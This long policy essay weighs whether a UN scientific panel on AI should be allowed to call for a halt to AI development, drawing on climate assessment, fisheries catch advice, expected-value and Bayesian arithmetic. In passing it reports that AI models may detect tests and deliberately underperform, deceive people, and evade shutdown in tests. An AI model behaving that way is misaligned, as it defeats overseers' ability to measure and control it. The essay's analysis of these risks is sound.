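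The review extends the argument to laws under which a scientific finding automatically triggers action. Under the US Clean Air Act, once the Environmental Protection Agency finds that a pollutant endangers public health, it must regulate, even where the required measures fit the problem badly. Interest groups therefore have a strong reason to fight over the science. They could have the same reason to fight over an AI panel's findings if those findings automatically stopped AI training, even if governments had written the rule.

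A panel that called for a halt would not usurp governments' power, because they could ignore its advice, just as a patient can refuse an operation that a doctor recommends. A weaker objection still holds, because a headline like "UN scientists demand a halt" would make refusal politically difficult, and the scientists would not have to answer for the losses from a halt if governments agreed.

The present arrangement is not especially democratic either. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that a small group in a handful of countries was making the decisions about AI, and that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". He was criticising companies and powerful states, but the principle applies equally to a committee of experts.

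### The same science, opposite advice

Simple arithmetic shows how two governments can accept the same science and still need opposite advice. Suppose a halt is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe without a halt, r is the share of that risk a halt would remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the loss from halting. L and C are in the same units.

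Let p be 1 percent, r one half and C 10. If L is 1,000, the expected benefit of a halt is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. This is less than C, so the halt is not worthwhile. If L is 5,000, the expected benefit is 25, and the halt is worthwhile. The advice changes when L passes 2,000, where the expected benefit equals C.

The two values of L need not reflect a disagreement about what would happen. Two governments might expect the same catastrophe with the same number of deaths, but one counts only the people alive at the time, while the other also counts the generations who would never be born. No experiment could show which is right. The cost, C, also depends on values. A country that hoped AI would provide medical care where there are few doctors might put C at 50, and would then oppose the halt even using the larger value of L.

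Estimating r is at least partly a factual matter, but it requires political forecasting as well as computer science. A halt might remove most of the risk if every government enforced it, but it might remove none, or even add to it, if it drove research into secret military laboratories. The UN panel is not allowed to assess military AI.

Even using expected values is a choice. Some people think a government should guard against an irreversible disaster even when the expected benefit is less than the cost. The New Atlantis review treats this precautionary approach as a policy strategy that research can inform but cannot justify on its own.

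So a panel that recommended a halt would have to choose a value for L, or at least assume it was large. If the panel didn't disclose that judgement, it would be practising what Pielke calls stealth advocacy.

This argument works only for some values of p. Rearranging the inequality shows that a halt is worthwhile when p exceeds C ÷ (r × L). With C at 10 and r at one half, that threshold is 2 percent for the government that sets L at 1,000 and 0.4 percent for the one that sets it at 5,000, so the two disagree about a halt only when p lies between those figures.

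| Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit if L = 1,000 | Expected benefit if L = 5,000 | Advice if the halt costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 2.5 | Both oppose a halt |
| 1% | 5 | 25 | They disagree |
| 5% | 25 | 125 | Both favour a halt |

At 5 percent, both governments would want the same thing, so the panel would not have to take sides. Pielke allows for such cases when he contrasts an expert's role as a tornado approaches with an expert's role in a debate on abortion policy. Nearly everyone in the tornado's path wants to survive, so knowing that it is coming more or less settles what they should do. If the risk from AI were high enough, a call to halt would be like a tornado warning, and the objection that it covertly promoted somebody's values would be much weaker.

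The first difficulty with applying this to AI today is that the panel has not published a value for p. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's September 2026 brief on the break-in at Hugging Face neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence of safety. If the members' private estimates ranged from 0.1 to 10 percent, they would cover every row of the table.

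The second difficulty is the word "reasonable" in the claim that every reasonable weighting agrees. A government that set L at 100 would want a halt only if p exceeded 20 percent. The panel would have to dismiss that government's values as unreasonable before it could claim agreement. Dismissing them might be easy in an extreme case, since few governments would openly say they cared little about human extinction. It is harder when the catastrophe is smaller or the halt would be long.

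A defender of the rule can also argue that a recommendation would add little in the clear cases. The panel could publish its estimate of p, along with a table of the probability at which a halt becomes worthwhile for various values of L and C. Each government could then look up the row that matches its own values. The mandate already allows conditional findings of this kind. They would lack the emphasis of a recommendation, though, and the AFP reporter complained that decades of unemphatic findings had changed too little.

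### Speaking outside the panel

The co-chairs' position allows scientists to campaign as individuals, and Bengio has done so on the question of a halt. In a March 2023 open letter, he and thousands of others asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 he signed a statement in favor of prohibiting the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Neither panel existed when he signed the letter, but by the time he signed the statement he had led the International AI Safety Report for almost two years. Its team published an update that same month.

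Bengio and Ressa sometimes say which role they are speaking in. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the Safety Report, Bengio said, as a researcher and not as the report's chair, that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement. At the July briefing, Ressa told a Canadian reporter that she was "speaking not as a panel chair" before discussing what citizens could do if governments failed to act.

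The events of September 2026 tested whether audiences notice the difference. Two days after the panel released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, Bengio spoke to the Security Council about the same kind of incident, this time making recommendations. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on his website, he asks governments to license the most advanced AI and require its developers to carry liability insurance. Developers would also have to satisfy outside experts that training or releasing a system was safe before doing so.

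Bengio's standard could produce a partial halt, though he did not call for a general one. He also told the Council that the companies had "no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks of their products. If he was right, they could not show that their most dangerous planned systems were safe to train, and a strict licensing authority would have to stop the training.

The text of the speech does not mention the panel or say in what capacity Bengio was speaking. A French official had announced him as the panel's vice-chair, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026) identified him as its co-chair, but both attributed the proposals to Bengio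 and neither reported that the panel had endorsed them. A careful reader could therefore distinguish his proposals from the panel's position, but a less careful one might have been unsure what the panel thought after also seeing Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), published the day before the speech with a headline saying the panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric.

The co-chairs also mix assessment with recommendation when they speak for the panel. At the July briefing, a Reuters journalist suggested to Bengio that the gap between rich and poor countries would need a broader initiative. He replied, according to the transcript, "I didn't say it, but yeah." When the last questioner asked how to improve the evidence, Bengio remarked that this was a request for a recommendation, then supported more investment in independent research. Ressa listed three changes that would help,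 including access for independent evaluators. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes Bengio as co-chair saying, "We need a coordinated international and democratic approach." In practice, the co-chairs seem to make recommendations that hardly anyone opposes and avoid contentious ones, and a call to halt development would clearly be contentious.

Pielke's theory gives two reasons to worry less about Bengio's advocacy. It is open rather than stealthy, and a committee can be balanced even if each member has strong opinions, provided that the opinions differ. But a co-chair has a larger role than an ordinary member of a forty-person panel. He presents the panel's findings, and a government that dislikes them can point to the petitions he has signed. Experiments can test whether such advocacy lowers trust.

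The AI panel could adopt guidance like the IPCC's, which discourages leaders from airing their own policy views. But this would weaken part of its co-chairs' answer to AFP, that scientists who want to influence policy can do so elsewhere. The panel could compromise by asking only its two co-chairs to stay out of policy debates during their terms, leaving the other thirty-eight members free to campaign. Its most famous advocate would then have to stop campaigning during the term, or the panel would have to find another co-chair.

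## The case for letting a panel call a halt

Hardly anyone has publicly asked either AI panel to call for a halt. Campaigners who want AI development to stop direct their demands at governments and companies, and critics of the UN panel mostly want other things from it. Manushya Foundation, a human-rights group based in Thailand, complained that the *Preliminary Report* "reeks of neutrality" and wanted the panel to name the ownership and business model of big technology companies as its central finding. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* asks for itemised declarations of interests and criticises the panel for smoothing over its members' disagreements.

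The case for calling for a halt therefore has to draw on arguments about other subjects, especially climate change. Its most defensible form covers only extreme cases. A panel would stick to assessment in ordinary years. If its members came to believe that some kind of AI development posed a grave and irreversible danger, they could call in the panel's name for that work to stop, and governments would remain free to refuse.

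### Evidence that arrives too late

Both panels accept that governments may have to act on AI before the evidence is conclusive. Ressa said at the July briefing that mistakes with AI may not be reversible, according to the United Nations transcript. Developers who stop training a model that would have been safe can start again later, but they may not get another chance if they continue with one that escapes human control. A government should therefore accept weaker evidence for a halt than it would if it could undo either mistake. Panel members are well placed to judge when the evidence is strong enough.

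The delay can be long compared with the pace of AI. Bengio told the same briefing that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, when a one-year study comes out, the newest systems can complete tasks three to eight times as long as the studied systems could. For a two-year study, the tasks are 11 to 64 times as long.

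Waiting might not settle the matter either. The panel notes that AI models may recognise when they are being tested and deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities. A reassuring result could then mean either that a model is harmless or that it detected the test and underperformed.

Assessments of this danger have quickly become outdated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote, based on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In September, the United Nations announced its panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in under the headline "Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026".

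But the evidence dilemma is also a reason not to act too soon, and a halt is not fully reversible. If a halt delays a new drug, resuming research won't help the patients who died waiting for it.

A more basic reply is that the argument is about how governments should decide under uncertainty, and it does not follow that a panel should tell them what to decide. The UN panel could report, within its mandate, that conclusive evidence about a particular danger will probably come too late to prevent it. That finding would give a government that took irreversible harm seriously a reason to halt development.

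Experts who accept the dilemma don't necessarily call for a halt, even when they are free to make recommendations. A UN advisory body that made recommendations in 2024 warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, "any response will come too late", as SpaceDaily reported. Yet it put its hopes in continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue. The UN panel itself lists harder tests, methods for examining the inside of models, and monitoring after release, then calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

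### What readers take from silence

A panel that describes a grave danger without recommending a response may leave readers thinking its members see no need for drastic action. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a drug can damage the heart and then renews the prescription. The patient will reasonably assume the drug is safe enough to keep taking. Many people who hear about the UN panel's findings won't know that the General Assembly barred it from giving advice, so they could draw a similar conclusion about AI. A panel that takes no position also leaves companies' plans in place, because companies will carry on unless somebody stops them.

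Ressa came close to this argument at the July briefing, when she said that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose out to louder voices. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* makes the related point that the panel's definition of AI gives little place to the people who design and build it. Governments use the panel's work as a reference, so this omission could carry over into their policies.

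Some of the press coverage points the other way. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns* (2026) summed up the *Preliminary Report* as concluding that "the moment to act is now", and said that the panel "calls for stronger independent evaluation". eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* quoted Ressa on the risks "to our species". No reader of these articles would think the panel was content with the way things were going. However, two articles are a small sample, and "act" could mean almost anything. Readers may learn that the members are alarmed without learning how far they would go in response.

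Lifting the rule could even make the panel's silence more misleading. Informed readers currently learn nothing when a report does not call for a halt, because the panel is not allowed to call for one. If the General Assembly allowed it to, every report without such a call would show that forty experts could have called for a halt and did not, and AI companies would surely point this out.

### The duty to warn

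In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Rowland later argued publicly for controls on these gases. In *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?*, the historian Naomi Oreskes recounts that some colleagues wanted to exclude him from assessments of ozone science because of his activism, although the panels sometimes included industry scientists. Rowland asked what use it was to develop a science that could make predictions if scientists would only "stand around and wait for them to come true".

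*A different kind of rigor*, a paper on the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, uses professional ethics to consider when scientists should speak out. Engineers and doctors have a duty to report dangers that they are trained to see and the public is not. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge has to tell someone, even if nobody asked for an inspection. According to Down To Earth's *Scientific reticence is a serious threat when it comes to climate change*, the paper proposes that scientists may have a similar duty. It also considers why they keep quiet, including fear of being wrong, losing funding and annoying colleagues.

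Some AI researchers already speak as if they had this duty. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, told a UN conference in July 2026 that AI systems were deceiving people and "launching nuclear weapons in tests". He called these results "fire alarms", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which took the quotation from a campaigner's post. A government can counter one professor's warning with another's reassurance, but it would find it harder to counter a joint statement from the UN panel, which describes itself as the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI.

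Researchers disagree about whether scientists are too quiet. The climate scientist James Hansen argued in 2007 that "scientific reticence" had led ice sheet experts to understate the danger of rapid sea-level rise. The science writer Philip Ball replied that their caution was commendable. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, questioned how common such reticence is. It conceded that assessments run a few years behind the research literature, but considered them generally more robust than individual papers.

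The UN panel can fulfil any duty to warn without calling for a halt, as it did when it warned of catastrophic outcomes. The comparison with doctors does not extend to advice, because a doctor can recommend an operation to a patient who has come for help getting well, whereas the UN panel answers to governments that want different things from AI. An engineer is a better comparison when the danger is as clear as Pielke's tornado, because everyone who crosses a bridge wants it to stay up.

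### What description achieved on climate

Some IPCC scientists shared the view of the AFP reporter who told the co-chairs that describing climate change "didn't work". In December 2023, five lead IPCC authors told The Guardian that scientists should have the right to prescribe policies and perhaps to oversee how governments carry them out. According to Salon's *Climate scientists need power to prescribe climate policies* (2023), Sonia Seneviratne, an IPCC vice-chair, said it was getting harder "to be policy relevant without being prescriptive". Gert-Jan Nabuurs, who had helped lead three IPCC reports, complained that the authors could not "make hard statements on what should be done" and that governments' influence over the IPCC was growing.

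Seneviratne's example of what scientists should be able to say was a conditional finding that governments need certain policies if they want to achieve an aim they have set. The 1.5°C report already made findings of this kind about emissions. Seneviratne wanted to extend them to measures such as phasing out fossil fuels, which is a smaller change than the word "prescribe" suggests.

Overseeing governments would be a much larger change, and opponents seized on it. *U.N. Climate Scientists Want Your Government To Answer To Them* (2023), published in the conservative American magazine The Federalist, called fossil fuel cuts and phaseouts "a terrifying proposition". The magazine would probably have opposed them whoever made the case, so its reaction is weak evidence of how an undecided government would respond.

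Glavovic, Smith and White (2021), in *The tragedy of climate change science*, went further than the five lead authors. Bruce Glavovic had himself coordinated an IPCC chapter on sea-level rise. The three researchers argued that an unwritten contract between science and society had broken down, because scientists had supplied the knowledge that governments paid for and governments had not acted on it. By their figures, global carbon dioxide emissions had risen 67 percent since the first IPCC report in 1990. They considered three options:

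- Scientists could carry on as before, which the researchers rejected because decades of evidence had not produced the necessary action.
- Scientists could do more social science and more advocacy, which they rejected because they saw no sign that these would work in time.
- Scientists could stop research that merely documents global warming, and refuse to take part in another IPCC assessment, until governments acted.

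The climate scientists chose to stop, and Grist's *Nobody is listening to climate scientists. What if they went on strike?* pointed out that this was a strike. A strike works when the other side needs what the strikers withhold. A government that had ignored five IPCC assessments would hardly miss the seventh, and might even welcome the silence. The IPCC began its seventh assessment in 2023 anyway.

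In a reply titled *Don't gloss over social science!*, Viktoria Cologna and Naomi Oreskes (2022) agreed that the world had largely failed to act, but denied that the contract had broken down. They argued that natural scientists had done their job well and that powerful political and cultural forces had obstructed action. They wanted more research in the social sciences and humanities to expose those forces. Lidskog and Sundqvist, in *Political Context*, report a wider dispute among scholars over whether the IPCC has managed to keep science and policy apart, and whether it should keep trying.

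Both sides of this exchange weaken the case for a panel calling a halt. If political power is the obstacle, a demand from scientists faces the same obstacle as a description of the problem. Glavovic and colleagues also think that advocacy failed as well as description, including Hansen's testimony to the US Congress in 1988 and the protests at which police later arrested him. None of these advocates spoke for the IPCC, though, so a call from the IPCC itself might have done better.

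The climate record may also be a poor guide to AI, because far fewer people would have to stop. Cutting emissions means changing how billions of people heat their homes, travel and grow food, while only a handful of companies have trained the most capable AI models. According to the UN panel, 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI clusters is in the United States and China. A call for a halt could achieve a great deal if it persuaded both governments, but would achieve much less if either refused, even if everyone else agreed.

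Glavovic and colleagues mention a more encouraging case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when some governments imposed drastic measures in response to scientists' warnings, even though the scientists had only partial answers. The researchers suggest that governments responded because the danger was acute, whereas governments had always thought of climate change as chronic. An AI panel might get a similar response after a serious accident, but the case for calling a halt depends on stopping development before one happens.

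### How much a call would tell governments

Governments can learn about experts' beliefs from a call to halt, but how much they learn depends on how readily those experts make such calls. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why. The figures that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI development will lead to catastrophe unless it stops. A cautious panel calls a halt with probability 0.50 if the danger is real and 0.02 if it is not. Now imagine 2,000 situations that look the same to the government. The danger is real in 100 of them, and the panel calls a halt in 50 of those. It also calls a halt in 38 of the 1,900 situations where the danger is not real. After a call, the probability that the danger is real is therefore

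50 ÷ (50 + 38) ≈ 57 percent.

A campaigning body calls a halt with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.60 if it is not. It would make 95 justified calls and 1,140 needless ones, so after its call the probability is

95 ÷ (95 + 1,140) ≈ 8 percent.

The campaigners miss far fewer real dangers than the panel does, but the government learns very little from their call, because they would probably have made it even if the danger weren't real. The panel is 25 times as likely to call a halt when the danger is real as when it isn't. For the campaigners, the ratio is only about 1.6.

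This difference can change a government's decision. In the earlier example of a halt that cost 10 and removed half the risk, a government that put the loss from a catastrophe at 100 wanted a halt only if the probability of one exceeded 20 percent. Its estimate of that probability would be well above 20 percent after a call from the cautious panel, but far below it after a call from the campaigners.

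The table adds a panel that has become less strict, and one that is barred from calling a halt at all.

| Body | Chance of a call if the danger is real | Chance of a call if it is not | Government's belief after a call | Government's belief if there is no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious panel | 50% | 2% | 57% | 2.6% |
| Less strict panel | 70% | 10% | 27% | 1.7% |
| Campaigning body | 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.7% |
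| Panel barred from calling | 0% | 0% | No call possible | 5% |

Governments learn more from a call for a halt if the panel makes such calls sparingly. The less strict panel catches 20 more of the 100 real dangers, but when it calls for a halt, the chance that the danger is real is 27 percent instead of 57. A panel could easily become less strict. If governments ignored its first call, its members would be tempted to make another about the next model on weaker evidence. After several years of calls and no catastrophe, governments would conclude that the panel called for halts too easily. They could conclude this even if a halt had prevented a disaster, because nobody would have seen the disaster.

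Even the cautious panel fails to call a halt in half of the cases where the danger is real, and 38 of its 88 calls are needless. Its silence also lowers the government's estimate of the probability of danger from 5 percent to 2.6 percent, whereas silence from a panel barred from calling a halt leaves that estimate unchanged. The General Assembly would have to weigh the value of a rare call against the false comfort governments might take from the years without one.

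The effect of a call for a halt depends on how restrained governments believe the panel to be. Suppose a government suspected, perhaps because of petitions Bengio had signed, that the panel would call for a halt needlessly 10 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. A call would then raise the government's estimate of the chance that a halt was needed to only about 21 percent, even if the panel were as careful as ever.

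Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in general terms. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker does not, and who wants a different response to it than the decision-maker does. In the main example, the adviser knows a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which could stand for the size of a danger. The adviser always wants a response stronger than the decision-maker's ideal by a fixed amount.

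If the adviser named an exact number, the decision-maker would suspect exaggeration and discount it, so only rough categories are believable. When the gap between what the two want is 0.01, the adviser can convey at most seven grades of danger. When it is 0.1, the adviser can convey only two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". When it is 0.25 or more, the adviser can convey nothing.

The gap varies by government. A government determined to lead the world in AI would see a wide gap between its own wishes and those of a panel prepared to call a halt, so it would discount the call heavily. One already worried about AI would see a small gap and believe more of the call. The 57 percent figure depends on governments agreeing about the panel's reliability, but on this model the governments that most need persuading would trust the panel least.

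Randall Calvert showed a more hopeful result in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), that a decision-maker who leans towards one option can sensibly consult an adviser who leans the same way. If even that adviser recommends the other option, the decision-maker has a strong reason to switch. An oil company's own geologist who says "Don't drill here" is more convincing than an environmental campaigner who says the same thing. A panel known to be reluctant to call a halt would have this advantage over campaigners.

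Calvert's result also bears on how the UN panel should vote, if governments let it call a halt. The most persuasive signatures would come from the four members who work for large American technology companies, because their employers would lose from a halt. A unanimity rule would guarantee those signatures on any call, but it would also give each of the four a veto. If 36 of the 40 votes were enough, the other members could call a halt without them, and governments would notice which members had not signed.

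## Governments set the pause conditions and the panel reports whether they are met

Governments could take the judgement about risk away from the panel by writing the pause conditions themselves. They might agree, for example, that developers must suspend training once any model can copy itself to outside computers without help. The panel would then report whether a model had reached that threshold. It would not choose the threshold, just as the IPCC did not choose the 1.5°C limit on warming.

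Governments would choose the condition before they knew whose companies would meet it first, so they might accept a stricter one than they would during a crisis. But they would have to agree on a condition, and then pause development as promised when the panel reported that a model had met it.

The closest working model comes from fishing. Every year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises governments on how much fish their boats can catch from stocks in the north-east Atlantic. When a stock falls too low, ICES advises them to catch none. Each member government appoints scientists to the committee that agrees the advice, according to ICES's *How we work*.

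### How ICES arrives at zero

Governments set the general aim in the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which includes guidelines for managing fish cautiously while seeking the maximum sustainable yield. This is the largest average catch that a stock can support over the long term. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) explains how its scientists turn the agreement's aim into numbers. They estimate the total weight of fish that can breed and compare it with two reference points. ICES starts to advise less fishing when the weight falls below the higher one, the *trigger*. If it falls below the lower one, the *limit*, the stock is at high risk of producing fewer young.

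The rule has three steps:

1. If the stock is at or above the trigger, ICES advises the fishing pressure that gives the maximum long-term yield.
2. If the stock is between the limit and the trigger, ICES reduces that pressure in proportion. A stock at 80 percent of the trigger gets 80 percent of the normal pressure.
3. If this reduction would not lift the stock above the limit, ICES looks for a smaller catch that would do so within the forecast period. If no catch is small enough, or if the forecast depends heavily on assumptions, ICES advises zero.

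Cod in the North Sea and neighbouring waters went through all three steps in the advice for 2026. The stock has three substocks, Northwestern, Viking and Southern, of which Southern was the weakest. ICES's *Cod in Subarea 4, divisions 6.a and 7.d, and Subdivision 20* (2025) puts the total weight of adult fish in the Southern substock at 9,259 tonnes in 2026. The forecasts imply a limit of about 14,000 tonnes and a trigger of about 19,800 tonnes.

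The substock was far below the trigger, so the first step did not apply. The normal fishing pressure for it is 0.231, on a scale that measures how fast fishing kills fish. Reducing this in proportion, as in the second step, gives

0.231 × 9,259 ÷ 19,800 ≈ 0.108.

That would have allowed a catch of 933 tonnes, but the substock would have reached only 13,219 tonnes in 2027, still below the limit. ICES therefore had to consider smaller catches. The table shows some of its forecasts.

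| Catch from the Southern substock in 2026 (tonnes) | Adult weight in 2027 (tonnes) | Chance of being below the limit in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,605 | 44% |
| 399 | 14,002 | 50% |
| 933 | 13,219 | 56% |
| 1,744 | 12,048 | 67% |
| 3,958 (fishing pressure stays at its 2025 level) | 8,905 | 89% |

ICES advised a zero catch, which the forecast figures alone did not require. ICES's *Guidelines for advice on fisheries that concurrently catch a mix of stocks* (2024) prescribe a zero catch where no level of fishing gives the stock a better than even chance of recovering above the limit. On the figures in the table, a catch slightly under 399 tonnes would have given it that chance. ICES cited "precautionary considerations" for advising zero, which its rule allows when a forecast is unreliable. Even with a written rule and decades of fisheries data, the scientists had to decide how far to trust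 their own forecast.

ICES also has more say over the threshold than the AI panel would have if governments alone set the pause conditions. Governments chose the aim, but ICES calculates the limit, and its long-term planning accepts a 5 percent chance that a stock will fall below that limit. Governments can replace the rule with their own management plan if ICES finds the plan cautious enough, but they had not agreed on one for this cod. In AI, a figure like that 5 percent would be the most contested part of the scheme, and a panel that supplied it would be proposing a pause condition, which its mandate forbids.

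### What ministers did with the advice

The three substocks mix outside the spawning season, and boats catch them together. To protect the Southern cod completely, governments would have had to stop fishing for all three, although the Northwestern substock was much healthier. ICES forecast a 6.8 percent chance that the Northwestern substock would be below its own limit after a catch of 8,670 tonnes. ICES therefore gave governments a second option, a total catch of 12,280 tonnes with none intended to come from the Southern substock. It warned that boats would catch some Southern cod anyway, which would raise that substock's chance of staying below its limit from 44 to 67 percent.

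In December 2025, Britain, the European Union and Norway set the cod catch limit at 14,034 tonnes, 14 percent above the higher option. In their *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), they "noted" the advice and wrote that the limit reflected the advice for the Southern substock and ICES's less cautious forecasts for the other two. They also closed more spawning grounds and capped catches in the central and southern North Sea at 250 tonnes for British boats and 1,500 for EU boats. They worried, among other things, that boats that had used up their cod quota would have to stop fishing for haddock and other species in the same waters.

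The advice still led the delegations to cut the catch limit by 44 percent from its 2025 level, which was 25,028 tonnes according to Fish Focus, a fishing news site. Norway's Institute of Marine Research (Havforskningsinstituttet), in *Gjev todelt kvoteråd om nordsjøtorsk også i år* (2026), nevertheless reported that the 2026 catch was expected to exceed the new limit, reaching 21,131 tonnes including fish thrown back. By then the Northwestern substock had also fallen below its limit, as the Southern one had, and ICES advised a catch of either zero or at most 8,574 tonnes for 2027. Part of this decline may come from a change in the calculations rather than overfishing, because ICES intended to use a revised cod assessment for the 2027 advice, according to its *Tiger team updates on progress towards addressing Northern Shelf cod challenges* (2026).

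Ministers treat other fish stocks similarly. According to Oceanographic's *Against the evidence, the UK continues to overfish its own waters*, 58 percent of Britain's catch limits for 2026 exceeded the scientific advice. *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas* found that EU ministers set six in ten limits above the advice between 2001 and 2019, though the average excess fell from 39 to 10 percent.

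These percentages are rough. Cefas, the government agency that produces the British figure, warns in *Assessing the sustainability of fishing catch limits for 2026* that the areas used for catch limits rarely match the areas ICES assesses, which leaves the comparison "potentially open to interpretation". Some of the excess is also deliberate. According to a government statement to the UK Parliament, it includes small limits for badly depleted stocks that boats catch by accident while fishing for something else. The Scottish Government's *Mixed fisheries and depleted stocks* records that British and EU negotiators agreed to "look beyond single stock catch advice" in such cases.

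If governments treated an AI panel's findings like this, a report that a model had met a pause condition might lead to smaller training runs or extra safeguards, but not to a halt. Partial limits on fishing still help cod, because every tonne left in the sea improves the stock's chances. Partial measures would help much less against a model that could escape human control, because a single escape might cause the harm the pause was meant to prevent.

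ICES does not campaign for its advice, but individual scientists do. In October 2026 it advised zero cod catches in the Irish Sea, the Celtic Sea and the English Channel as well. *Scientists again advise zero cod catch in UK waters* (Cahill, 2026) reported in the same week that 29 scientists had written to Britain's environment secretary urging limits in line with the advice. The UN panel's co-chairs also favour leaving campaigning to individual scientists.

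### Who would certify a scientific consensus

Campaigners have already proposed a condition that scientists would have to judge. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 demands a ban on developing AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that organised the statement, gives its text in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* and has collected more than 71,000 signatures, including Bengio's.

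Under an ordinary pause condition, development continues until the panel finds that a model has met the condition, so companies can carry on while experts disagree. The ban in the statement would stop development first and allow it to resume only when experts agree, so disagreement would keep the ban in place. A government that expected experts to be divided for years would have a strong reason to prefer one version or the other.

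Public support would be fairly easy to check, because pollsters can ask about it. Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64 percent agreement with the statement and 5 percent support for the status quo. Scientific consensus is harder to check, because the statement doesn't specify who would certify it, how broad it must be or whose opinion counts.

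The UN panel is an obvious candidate to report whether the conditions are met, because the General Assembly appointed it to speak for science on AI. But Ressa told the July briefing that its members include doctors, economists, a philosopher and a journalist, according to the UN transcript, so their agreement would not amount to a consensus among the people who study how to control advanced AI. Some members would also have a stake in the answer. Bengio would be ruling on a condition he had publicly endorsed, and the four members with jobs at large American technology companies might gain if the panel found superintelligence safe to build.

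The International AI Safety Report has more specialised writers, but Bengio, who signed the statement, has final responsibility for the report's text and so would make the final decision. A survey of researchers would avoid relying on any small group, but its result would depend on who was asked. Most people who build the most capable models work for the companies that want to proceed, and a survey of every computer scientist would include thousands who had never worked on the problem.

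At present it hardly matters who does the certifying, because any honest certifier would report that there is no such consensus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written up in July, sets out what more than 100 contributors agreed researchers should study next. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese companies. Their list includes practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and tests that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers who still need these cannot yet know that superintelligence would be controllable.

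The choice of certifier would start to matter once experts disagreed. By then some developers would probably have published encouraging results from weaker systems, and the dispute would be over whether the same methods would work on a system nobody had built. The certifier would have to decide how much disagreement a "broad" consensus allows.

### One vote out of forty

Governments could remove that vagueness by requiring a vote. Suppose they agreed to halt a certain kind of training if at least two-thirds of the UN panel's 40 members judged that a model had met a pause condition. Companies would have to stop if 27 members agreed but could continue if only 26 did, even though the evidence would be almost the same in both cases.

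All the political pressure would then fall on a single vote. If 27 members were about to vote yes, a company that wanted to avoid the halt would need to change only one mind, and it could pick whichever of the 27 seemed easiest to move. Suppose it had just a 2 percent chance of persuading each of them, independently of the others. Its chance of persuading at least one would be

1 − 0.98²⁷ ≈ 42 percent.

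If 33 members were in favour, an opponent of a halt would have to persuade seven of them, and its chance of success would be close to zero. Campaigners for a halt would have the same incentive to persuade members. If 26 members were in favour, the campaigners would need to persuade only one of the 14 who disagreed. With the same 2 percent chance of persuading each one, they would succeed about 25 percent of the time.

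An employer, a minister at home or colleagues whose research money was at risk could influence a panel member without bribes or threats, by phrasing their request as a scientific doubt. The member could then comply by saying that the tests were not yet convincing, without arguing against a halt.

Members would also exercise discretion before they voted, when they decided which tests to count. Suppose the condition is met when a model evades shutdown in more than half of all tests, and a model does so in 52 out of 100. Some members object that five of the tests in which it evaded shutdown were unrealistic. Without those five, the score is 47 out of 95, or 49.5 percent. The objection might be sound, but members would know that accepting it meant the condition was no longer met, and outsiders could not tell whether that knowledge had influenced them.

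Something similar already happens in fisheries, where critics dispute the science behind catch advice. Another Fish Focus article accepts that the Southern cod are in trouble but disputes the assumption that they mix with the northern substocks, which ICES used to extend its zero-catch advice to the northern fish. Critics can also point to real mistakes. FiskerForum's *Downward revision of ICES Northern Shelf Cod advice* reports that ICES lowered its cod advice for 2025 after finding an error in its forecasting model. These disputes arise even though ministers can ignore the advice. A finding under the US Clean Air Act, by contrast, forces regulators to act.

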